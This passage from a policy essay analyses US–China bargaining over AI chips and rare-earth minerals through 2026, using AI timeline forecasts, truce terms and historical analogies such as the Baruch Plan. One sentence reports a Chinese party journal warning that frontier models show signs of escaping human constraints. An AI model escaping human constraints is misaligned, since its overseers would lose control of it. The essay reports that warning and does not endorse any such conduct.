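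The US government's quick response suggests it expects the dependence to last for some years. In July 2025, the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, well above the market price at the time. Without such a guarantee, Chinese producers could lower their prices and bankrupt a new competitor before its plant was finished. China can also slow the decline in other ways. In 2023, it banned exports of its technology for separating rare earths and making magnets, much as the US bans sales of advanced chipmaking machines.

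China's lead also shrinks when Beijing uses it as leverage. Companies had little reason to pay more for magnets from outside China until Beijing restricted exports in 2025, and the largest American commitments came soon afterward. Jensen Huang expects American chip controls to have the same effect, but the evidence is clearer for magnets because a magnet plant takes about three years to build, while an advanced chip industry takes decades.

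If MP Materials keeps to its schedule, China's hold on magnets will start to weaken significantly around 2028, about when Epoch AI expects the American lead in yearly chip output to start falling faster. Both leads would then shrink during a five-year chips-for-minerals deal signed in 2027. If the magnet plants ran two years late, the US would still depend on Chinese magnets in 2030, when Huawei might already be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Delays at Chinese memory factories would instead favor the US.

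## Forecasts of AI progress and the case for dealing now or waiting

The American chip lead is worth most in a negotiation if it is still large when AI becomes decisive, meaning so capable that the country with more of it gains a lasting economic or military advantage. Chinese chip factories that catch up in 2035 will be too late if AI becomes decisive in 2029, but ten years early if that happens in 2045, when China's leads in electricity and robots will also matter more.

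Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much the expected date of decisive AI matters. If the US strictly enforces its export controls and Chinese chip production goes well, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 12 in 2027 to 5 in 2030. At that rate, it would be about 2 in 2033, and China would catch up around 2035. Extending a three-year trend that far is little better than guessing, and if Chinese production goes badly, the ratio instead rises to 17 by 2030. Under either scenario, the American government can plan on a large lead if it expects decisive AI before 2030, but not if it expects it in 2040.

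### When forecasters expect AI to match human experts

The most systematic recent forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked whether, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039.

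The 2050 figure sounds earlier than it is. With only an 80 percent chance that the milestone comes at all, the overall chance is about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is approximate.)

Forecasts made in November 2026 give much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

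| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
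| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent likely before 2029 |

Patel's milestone is harder to reach than the panel's because it compares AI with the best experts instead of the 90th percentile. Patel still expects it about twenty years sooner, so the different definitions don't explain the gap.

Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Patel argues that much of AI research is like this, because a developer only needs to know whether a change improves training and can find out by experiment. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel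 replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. If Kokotajlo is right, the chips already installed when it starts matter most, and most of those are American. If Erdil is right, progress will depend more on chips made through the 2030s, when China's output may be much larger.

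The panel's dates deserve less weight than its size suggests, because the survey closed before most of 2026's progress. The survey also asked about METR's benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. This suggests that the panel underestimated progress on software tasks, the part of its forecast we can check, though it doesn't show that AI will soon outperform professionals in every occupation.

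Individual forecasts also change a lot. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then sooner in 2026. Patel's estimate moved by several years in about three months. Over a five-year deal, each government's expected date for decisive AI could change more than the chip balance does. A deal that looked fair at signing could then look lopsided before either side had built anything new.

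### Who gains by waiting

Most of the American debate fits into four cases, depending on when decisive AI arrives and whether the American chip lead grows or shrinks. McGuire expects the lead to grow. According to Just Security, American leverage is eroding, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that refusing to sell chips speeds the erosion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to use the lead while it lasts to develop AI more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

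| | American chip lead holds | American chip lead shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI before about 2030 | The US gains by waiting, until AI arrives. China gains by dealing now. (McGuire's forecast fits here, and Amodei starts from it.) | The US gains by dealing now. China gains by waiting, but not for long. (Anthropic warns of this case.) |
| Decisive AI in the 2040s | The US gains a little by waiting. (No clear advocate.) | China gains by waiting. The US gains by dealing now. (Just Security and Brookings fear this case.) |

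If AI comes early and the US keeps its lead, the American outside option improves every year because racing looks increasingly likely to succeed, so China would get better terms now than in 2028. But the US can wait too long, since there is little to bargain over once decisive AI exists. If the race is dangerous, both countries also face that danger for as long as they wait.

If AI comes early and the US lead shrinks, the cause is probably chip sales, rentals and smuggling, since Chinese factories are unlikely to close much of the gap before 2028. The good options for the US are then to stop these losses or to sell its chips for something valuable while they are still scarce in China.

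If AI comes late and the US keeps its lead, neither side has much reason to hurry into a deal. China's hold on rare-earth magnets should weaken from about 2028, so the US gains somewhat by waiting. China's leads in electricity and robots may keep growing, but they are hard to use in AI without chips. This scenario requires China to fail at advanced chipmaking for another fifteen years, which may be why nobody bases an argument on it.

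If advanced AI comes late and the US lead shrinks, China does best by waiting. The US should want to deal early, but a deal signed in 2027 is unlikely to bind a much stronger China in 2040, so the US would need concessions that China can't take back.

### If the American lead keeps growing

McGuire expected the American advantage in AI hardware to "persist and expand," with the gap between the best American and Chinese chips growing from fivefold to seventeenfold by late 2027. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs projected nine times as much by 2027. The compute that a leading training run needs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the number of leading training runs that Huawei's yearly chip output could support would fall by about half in 2027, even in McGuire's aggressive case, where Huawei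 doubles its output that year.

McGuire concludes that the US should keep its export controls. It is natural to infer that the US need not hurry to bargain. This inference is sound until about 2028, because later estimates also show the lead in yearly production holding until then. It is weak for the 2030s, because McGuire's production forecast ends in 2027 and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall much faster once Chinese memory production expands.

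Waiting also worked for China in 2025, even though its chips were falling further behind. The US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April, then promised in July to license them again. Beijing responded by blocking H20 imports, which McGuire thinks was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. In December the Trump administration approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Jensen Huang was also pressing for sales, so China's refusal may not have been the cause. But the US did offer China better terms while the American lead was growing.

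### If American leverage is eroding

Just Security blames Chinese persistence and American inconsistency. It cites an estimate by Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, that in nearly every year since 2014 China has invested as much in chips as the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes chip factories, provides in total ($52.7 billion). Its evidence that China is catching up technically is weaker, because it points to China's 7 nm chips, and SMIC is still on 7 nm while TSMC has moved on to 3 nm.

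Just Security thinks the US lead is eroding but opposes trading it away quickly. It argues that advanced chips are too important to trade for soybean purchases, and that offering them showed Xi that American security controls are negotiable. It would put the tightest controls on chipmaking machines, which are much harder to smuggle than chips. This fits the bargaining models, in which the most harmful concessions are those that keep adding to the other side's power.

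Brookings argues that a shortage of American chips gives Chinese companies a larger market and more reason to invest, and that the US should therefore sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones. Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and if its AI chips nearly matched American ones, many countries might buy whole AI systems from Huawei. A commentary from Harvard Kennedy School likewise reports that US export controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China.

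The argument holds up better for software than for chip production. DeepSeek has moved much of its work to Huawei's chips, which weakens later American threats. But Huawei already can't meet demand at home, and shortages of memory and manufacturing tools limit its output, so a still larger market would not help it make more chips this year. China also seems determined to use its own chips even when it can buy American ones. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause H200 purchases and use Chinese chips instead.

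The date of decisive AI changes what the US should be willing to sell. If it comes in the 2040s, selling finished chips in 2027 would do the US little harm, because they will be obsolete by 2040, and may slow Chinese investment. Chipmaking machines would be the more worrying sale in that case, because a machine sold in 2027 could still be helping Chinese engineers to learn in the 2030s. If decisive AI comes in 2029, chips are the more dangerous sale, because China can train models on them at once, while a new production line might barely be running.

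### Using the lead to slow down

Amodei's two essays concern AI that arrives soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He expected the US to keep its lead if it slowed down. The November essay opposes stopping or pausing AI, and restates his earlier proposal that the US coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Amodei's answer to people who worry about China, which is that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

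Avi Parrack (2026) tries to measure that advantage in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* American developers are only a few months ahead in research, and a slowdown or a theft could erase that lead. But Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

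The American developer could therefore match the Chinese one's pace with 29 percent of its compute and spend the other 71 percent on safety, security and serving customers. But if the national ratio fell from 9 to 3 by 2030, as in Rhodium Group's scenario where Trump trades chip access and Chinese production goes well, and the developers' ratio fell in proportion, matching the Chinese developer would take 86 percent. In that case, the ability to slow down safely is also a wasting advantage, and it is easiest to use now.

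China could also concentrate its compute in one developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats this as more important than the gap in total compute. Suppose China pooled all its compute and five American developers split nine times as much equally. Each American developer would have 1.8 times as much compute as China's developer but do research only about 1.3 times as fast. It would need 56 percent of its compute to keep pace with China, so it could still slow down, but with much less room for mistakes.

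Amodei asks China to coordinate on safety while the US keeps denying it chips, so China would get little beyond a safer race. Kokotajlo suggested in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Cox that the US should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to do the same. Because Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress, slowing the US would also slow China. If that is right, the US could get part of the slowdown it wants before China signs anything. According to the interview, the president would decide in 2028 or 2029, which would be too late if Patel's earliest date is correct.

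### Chinese analysts on whose side time is on

Chinese commentators immediately noticed the conflict in Amodei's proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the reactions of three researchers quoted in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) included the words "hostile" and "groundless." Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

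The closest thing to a claim that time favors China came two days later, when the Global Times reported that Chinese experts saw the American debate over slowing down as anxiety about losing a lead. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, wrote that both American camps want to contain China as it closes the gap. The newspaper chooses which experts to quote and writes partly for foreigners, so this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government expects.

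Other Chinese writers focus on who will use AI, and where. A scholar published by Fudan University complained that as Washington restricted more technologies, "the actual boundary of the 'small yard' kept expanding," using the Biden administration's name for the few technologies it meant to guard closely. The scholar thinks Washington's aim has since shifted from restricting China to dominating the world's AI systems. The scholar Di Dongsheng's answer is to win over other countries with cheap, open models, according to the introduction to an English translation of Di's work in *China's AI Strategy*. That strategy takes years to work and doesn't need the best chips, so it suits a country that expects AI's importance to grow gradually.

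Some Chinese insiders are less confident. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, warned that enthusiasm for Chinese open models can give a misleading picture of the race, according to eWeek. Others expect AI to advance quickly. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that AI would probably match his own specialist programming within six months or a year. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

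### When both sides expect to gain by waiting

An American who expects advanced AI before 2030 and a Chinese official who expects it in the 2040s can both believe that the timing favors their own side, which political scientists call *mutual optimism*. The American thinks the race will end while the US has far more chips, and the Chinese official thinks it will go on until Chinese factories have caught up. They could agree on every estimate of chip production and still disagree about who will be ahead, because they are thinking of different years.

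Suppose a deal signed now would give the two countries benefits worth 100 to divide, and waiting would destroy 20 of that through the cost and danger of the race. Each side expects some share of the remaining 80 if they wait, and won't accept less than that today.

| Share the US expects | Share China expects | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
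| 70% | 70% | 56 | 56 | 112 | No |
| 30% | 70% | 24 | 56 | 80 | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | 56 | 24 | 80 | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | 24 | 24 | 48 | Yes |

If both are optimistic, their demands add up to 112, but there is only 100 to share. If either side became pessimistic, the total would fall to 80, and a deal would leave both better off than they expect to be by waiting. The two could therefore settle if the American government believed Just Security or the Chinese government shared Tang's doubts, even if the other side remained confident.

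Mutual optimism differs from the commitment problem, in which both sides agree about where power is heading. Here the two governments disagree about which side is rising, even though the rising side might keep every promise. Better information can help, since one of them must be wrong. Inspectors could count chips and memory wafers, but neither government can check in advance when decisive AI will arrive.

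The two governments probably are not this far apart. President Trump said in September 2026 that America was ahead of China in AI and should stay ahead (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). That shows confidence about the present but says little about what he expects by 2035. Chinese confidence is mostly about models and markets, and a government could be confident about both and still fear a chip shortage.

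As in the bargaining models, fear of the race makes a deal easier to reach. In the example, a deal fails only if the two expected shares add up to more than 125 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If both governments believed that, and believed a deal would prevent it, waiting would destroy half of the expected benefits. Even if each expected to win all of the remainder, their demands would total no more than 100 percent of the benefits.

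If neither government becomes that frightened, the disagreement will end as evidence accumulates. By 2030 it should be clearer whether Huawei can make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year and whether AI has matched the best human researchers. The government that turns out to be wrong will then want a deal, but it will have less to offer, and the other will have less reason to agree.

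## How Washington and Beijing have bargained since 2025

Neither government has published an estimate of who gains by waiting, but since 2025 both have had to decide how long their bargains should last and who should make concessions first. In the bargaining models, a government that expects to grow weaker wants early concessions and binding terms, while one that expects to grow stronger is happy to promise later concessions. The terms they chose are therefore some evidence of what they expect.

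### Restrictions and counter-restrictions in 2025

In April 2025, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Negotiators met in Geneva in May and cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. China also agreed to end its retaliation, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025).

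The Geneva deal nearly failed within weeks. Washington complained that China was approving rare-earth exports too slowly, and it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Negotiators needed another round of talks in London in June to restore the deal. In August the two governments extended the tariff cuts for another 90 days.

The next round was about export controls. In late September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, under what is known as the affiliates rule. On October 9 Beijing announced rare-earth controls that covered some products made outside China. Trump and Xi met in Busan three weeks later, and each agreed to suspend the newest measure. Both sides lost little, because they were mostly trading away threats they had made within the previous five weeks. The deal left the US chip lead and China's refineries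 intact.

### The one-year truce

During the Busan truce, which ran for a year until November 10, 2026, the US suspended the affiliates rule and kept its higher tariffs on hold, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China promised general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It also promised to buy 25 million metric tons of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The White House's list did not mention sales of advanced AI chips to China.

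The White House wrote that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but Beijing treated the promise as a temporary waiver. When the truce was about to expire, Beijing renewed the waivers for certain minerals only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Beijing has not repealed the controls, so it can restore them by letting the waivers expire. Washington structured its own concessions the same way.

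This default makes it easy for either side to leave the deal and limits how much anyone can rely on it. An American magnet buyer whose supply is legally secure for two months has good reason to keep looking for a supplier outside China. If Beijing mainly wanted to preserve its minerals lead, it would do better to guarantee supplies for many years, which would discourage competitors from building plants. Instead it has kept the threat of restricting them, which fits a government that expects the lead to shrink anyway or one that doesn't trust the US.

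### Licensed chips that China turned away

Washington dealt with AI chips separately from the truce. When it promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that the US wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it and then blocked imports. In December the Trump administration approved exports of the far more powerful H200 to China.

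Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By July, according to an American trade official, very few had been delivered to China and Hong Kong combined. In September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

If every company had bought its full allowance of H200s, China would have gained about 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026. But if Huawei reaches Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, it will make that much compute every two or three weeks that year. A government planning for 2035 might therefore consider the H200s a small loss, while one that expected AI to become decisive in 2028 would find them much harder to turn down.

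Chinese companies clearly want the compute, since they already rent it abroad and buy smuggled chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centers. The refusal of the H200 was therefore a government decision made despite strong commercial demand.

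Developers without Nvidia chips write their software for Huawei's, which gives Beijing a reason to accept less compute now in return for a stronger chip industry in a few years. Protecting Huawei's sales can't be the whole reason, because Huawei already can't meet demand at home.

Other explanations fit some of the same facts. McGuire sees Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic. But Beijing was still blocking the H200 nine months after Washington approved it, so a tactic alone seems less likely, unless Beijing was holding out for a newer chip. Security fears may also have played a part, but they don't easily explain why Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware in their operations abroad, where American cloud companies run some of the machines.

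China lost little by refusing H200s as long as its firms could rent similar or better chips in Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to end much of this renting. If Washington keeps licensing H200s and Chinese customs still turns them away in 2027, Beijing must value its own chip industry well above extra compute in the next year or two. If China starts letting them in, it probably refused them earlier because renting was good enough.

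### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it. According to Stan, the US trade representative said afterward that chip export controls had not come up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases through 2028, in addition to the soybeans, but doesn't mention AI or chips. The two leaders also created a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment.

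Rare earths came up again in Beijing, six months after China had promised general licenses. China agreed to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment and technology. Selling the technology would be the more lasting concession, because American companies that knew how to refine the metals could do without China.

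By September the truce had less than two months left. On September 21 the Financial Times reported that negotiators had failed to agree on an extension, according to a headline carried by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and announced an extension until January 10, 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent told Fox News the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal" but did not promise to finish one by January. He had said earlier that the idea came from the Chinese side, according to Now Finance's *貝森特:「停火期」延至明年1月 以磋商更大協議* (2026).

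Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their governments proposed lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The White House said the two countries would keep working so that mineral shipments "return to appropriate levels," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This was the third meeting in eleven months at which the US had negotiated over these minerals, and China's promise had become vaguer each time.

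The Washington summit also produced the first formal agreements on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the usual term, AI. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

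Public accounts give no end date for the AI channel. Neither government gives up any compute, minerals or money by agreeing to talk, so neither has much reason to want a way out. For the same reason, the channel is weak evidence of how either government values time.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 16, 2026, the US announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced American AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls depended mostly on where a chip went, while this one also depends on who uses it.

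In 2025 Washington suspended the affiliates rule for one year, after which the restriction would return automatically. A new export rule normally stays in force until the Commerce Department changes it. American restrictions therefore last longer by default than American concessions, which makes them a better guide to what Washington wants over several years.

The meeting lasted an hour. Trump told NBC afterward that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence, but that they "didn't get into the definition." The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it. The two leaders also agreed to keep the truce going, but BigGo Finance reported no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

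Trump and Xi will probably meet again soon. On December 5 Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). In July, American planners were already treating the summit as a setting for such a meeting, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The truce expires less than four weeks after the summit ends.

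### What officials have said about time

China's plans for self-reliance run much longer than its truces with the US and don't depend on the US renewing them. A week before the Busan meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The government's draft plan for data centers running mostly on Chinese chips has a 2028 target date.

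Xi asks the US for "strategic stability." The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, explained this as a predictable relationship in which Washington does not impede China's rise, and said Trump wants to open the Chinese market to American business. China's Commerce Ministry used similar language about the September extension, saying it would give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment," according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). A government that expects to gain from several quiet years would ask for this, but so would one that dislikes tariffs.

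American officials have been more specific about how long China's lead in rare earths will last than about how long their own lead in AI will. Days after Busan, Bessent predicted that the US would escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths within one to two years. A year later the White House was still pressing Beijing about shortages, and MP Materials does not expect to start commissioning its large magnet plant until 2028. If Washington believed Bessent's schedule, a one-year truce was a sensible way to gain time. Trump said America is ahead in AI but gave no date by which the race might be over.

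Any government in a negotiation has reason to say that time is on its side, so its admissions are more useful evidence than its statements of confidence. With his prediction, Bessent conceded that the US could not yet do without Chinese minerals. The clearest Chinese admission concerns the danger of AI. Two months after Beijing dismissed the American slowdown proposal, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

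A journal essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and this one may be partly for foreign readers. But if China's leaders share its view, they have less to gain by waiting than their industrial plans suggest, because the race itself would be dangerous for them. They could then want a safety agreement soon but a chip agreement late or not at all.

### Why the renewals are short

| Bargain | How long it suspends tariffs and controls | Promises that last longer |
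|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | 90 days, then 90 more | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | One year | Soybean purchases through 2028 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No change | Other farm purchases through 2028 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two months, to January 10, 2027 | Coal purchases in 2027 and 2028; AI dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No change | "Minimum guardrails," undefined |

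Most of the multi-year promises are to buy things. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy, and that farm trade is easier than AI or chip controls. China also gives up no leverage by buying soybeans, since it can stop at any time.

The purchases end in 2028, the last full year of Trump's term. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." That personal guarantee is the weak point of any longer bargain between them, because Trump leaves office in January 2029 and can't bind the next president. A five-year exchange of chips and minerals would face this commitment problem.

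In the November renewal, China extended its mineral waivers and its suspensions of tariffs, port fees and sanctions on five American-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, each by two months. Short terms make sense for two governments that don't know which way the balance is moving, since each can wait for news about Chinese memory factories or Western magnet plants before agreeing to anything longer. But if Beijing had been weighing how fast each advantage would shrink, it would probably have chosen different terms for minerals and port fees. The truce also never covered the AI chips that matter most to the balance.

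Domestic politics explains some of the dates. The two extra months cover both the Shenzhen and Miami summits, as Now Finance noted, so each leader could host the other's delegation without a trade war. The original deadline, November 10, fell a week after the American midterm elections, but this may be a coincidence because negotiators inherited the date from the 2025 tariff truce. Politics may also explain the timing of the chip rule. When Trump left for Shenzhen, the Cabinet was divided over how to respond to a growing scandal about advanced American chips reaching China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026).

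The evidence for distrust is more direct. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the extension would give both sides time to evaluate how they were carrying out the existing arrangement. Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on its other farm purchases. American complaints about mineral shipments continued through every summit.

A separate problem is that nobody knows what American tariffs will be. Courts struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and Washington plans to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. When Beijing renewed the truce in November, it warned that it would adjust its own tariffs depending on what the US did next. A government would be unwise to sign a long truce before knowing which tariffs the truce would cover.

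The four explanations lead to different expectations about what happens after January 10.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the balance | The two sides settle tariffs for years but keep minerals and chips on short terms | Minerals get a term of several years before anyone knows how the new factories have done |
| Domestic politics | New deadlines keep falling just after elections or summits | A long deal arrives with no summit or election near |
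| Distrust | Longer terms follow months of normal mineral shipments and farm purchases | Terms stay short although both sides keep their promises |
| Unsettled tariff law | Longer terms follow soon after the US fixes its new tariffs | Terms stay short after the tariffs are fixed |

Distrust and unsettled tariff law seem to explain the two-month extension best so far, so the short renewals are weak evidence of how either government sees the AI balance. The moves each government made alone are better evidence, because each gave up or risked something to make them. Beijing gave up the equivalent of most of a year of Huawei's output by refusing H200s, and Washington risked a summit to restrict rented chips. Each acted as if its position in a few years mattered more than a better bargain now, although the scandal over chips may have prompted Washington to act when it did.

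If Trump and Xi agree on a larger deal in Miami or soon after, the order in which the two sides deliver their concessions will deserve more attention than the deal's length. A Chinese government that expected to be stronger by 2030 would offer purchases spread over many years and ask for little more than calm relations. If it expected its hold on minerals to weaken from 2028, it would want something it could keep, such as chipmaking machines, in return for a long-term guarantee of rare earth supplies.

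## Historical cases of bargaining while the balance moved

Historians will not learn for years what Washington and Beijing expected when they signed their short truces. Older bargains are easier to judge, because we can compare what each government expected with how the balance moved. Three of them resemble the US–China problem: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, the 1922 Washington naval treaty, and the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, agreed in 1972.

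### Stimson's case for an early approach to Moscow

In September 1945, when only the US had atomic bombs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought the monopoly would not last. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he asked how long the country could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority." He guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, but he thought the exact date mattered less than whether the Soviets would be willing partners once they had one.

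Stimson proposed that the US approach Moscow directly after talking to Britain. The US would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He did not want an international conference because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from many small nations seriously.

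He admitted that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and that it might get the Soviets a bomb a little sooner. He thought it more dangerous to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," which would make them more suspicious and spur them to work harder on their own bomb. At the Potsdam conference that summer, he had doubted it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. By September he had concluded that the US could not use the bomb as a lever to change the Soviet system.

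Stimson treated the US atomic monopoly as a wasting advantage, but he did not want to trade it for up-front concessions, as the bargaining models would recommend. He asked only for matching restraint and hoped that trust would lead the Soviets to keep their promises. He noted that many Americans saw the bomb as a "substantial offset" to growing Soviet influence in Europe, and he warned that the offset would not last.

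Robert Patterson, acting secretary of war after Stimson left, supported the direct approach in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, written after the cabinet discussed the idea on September 21. Truman took the question to the new United Nations instead.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, he told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with uranium mining, and send inspectors into every country. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto punishment for its own violations.

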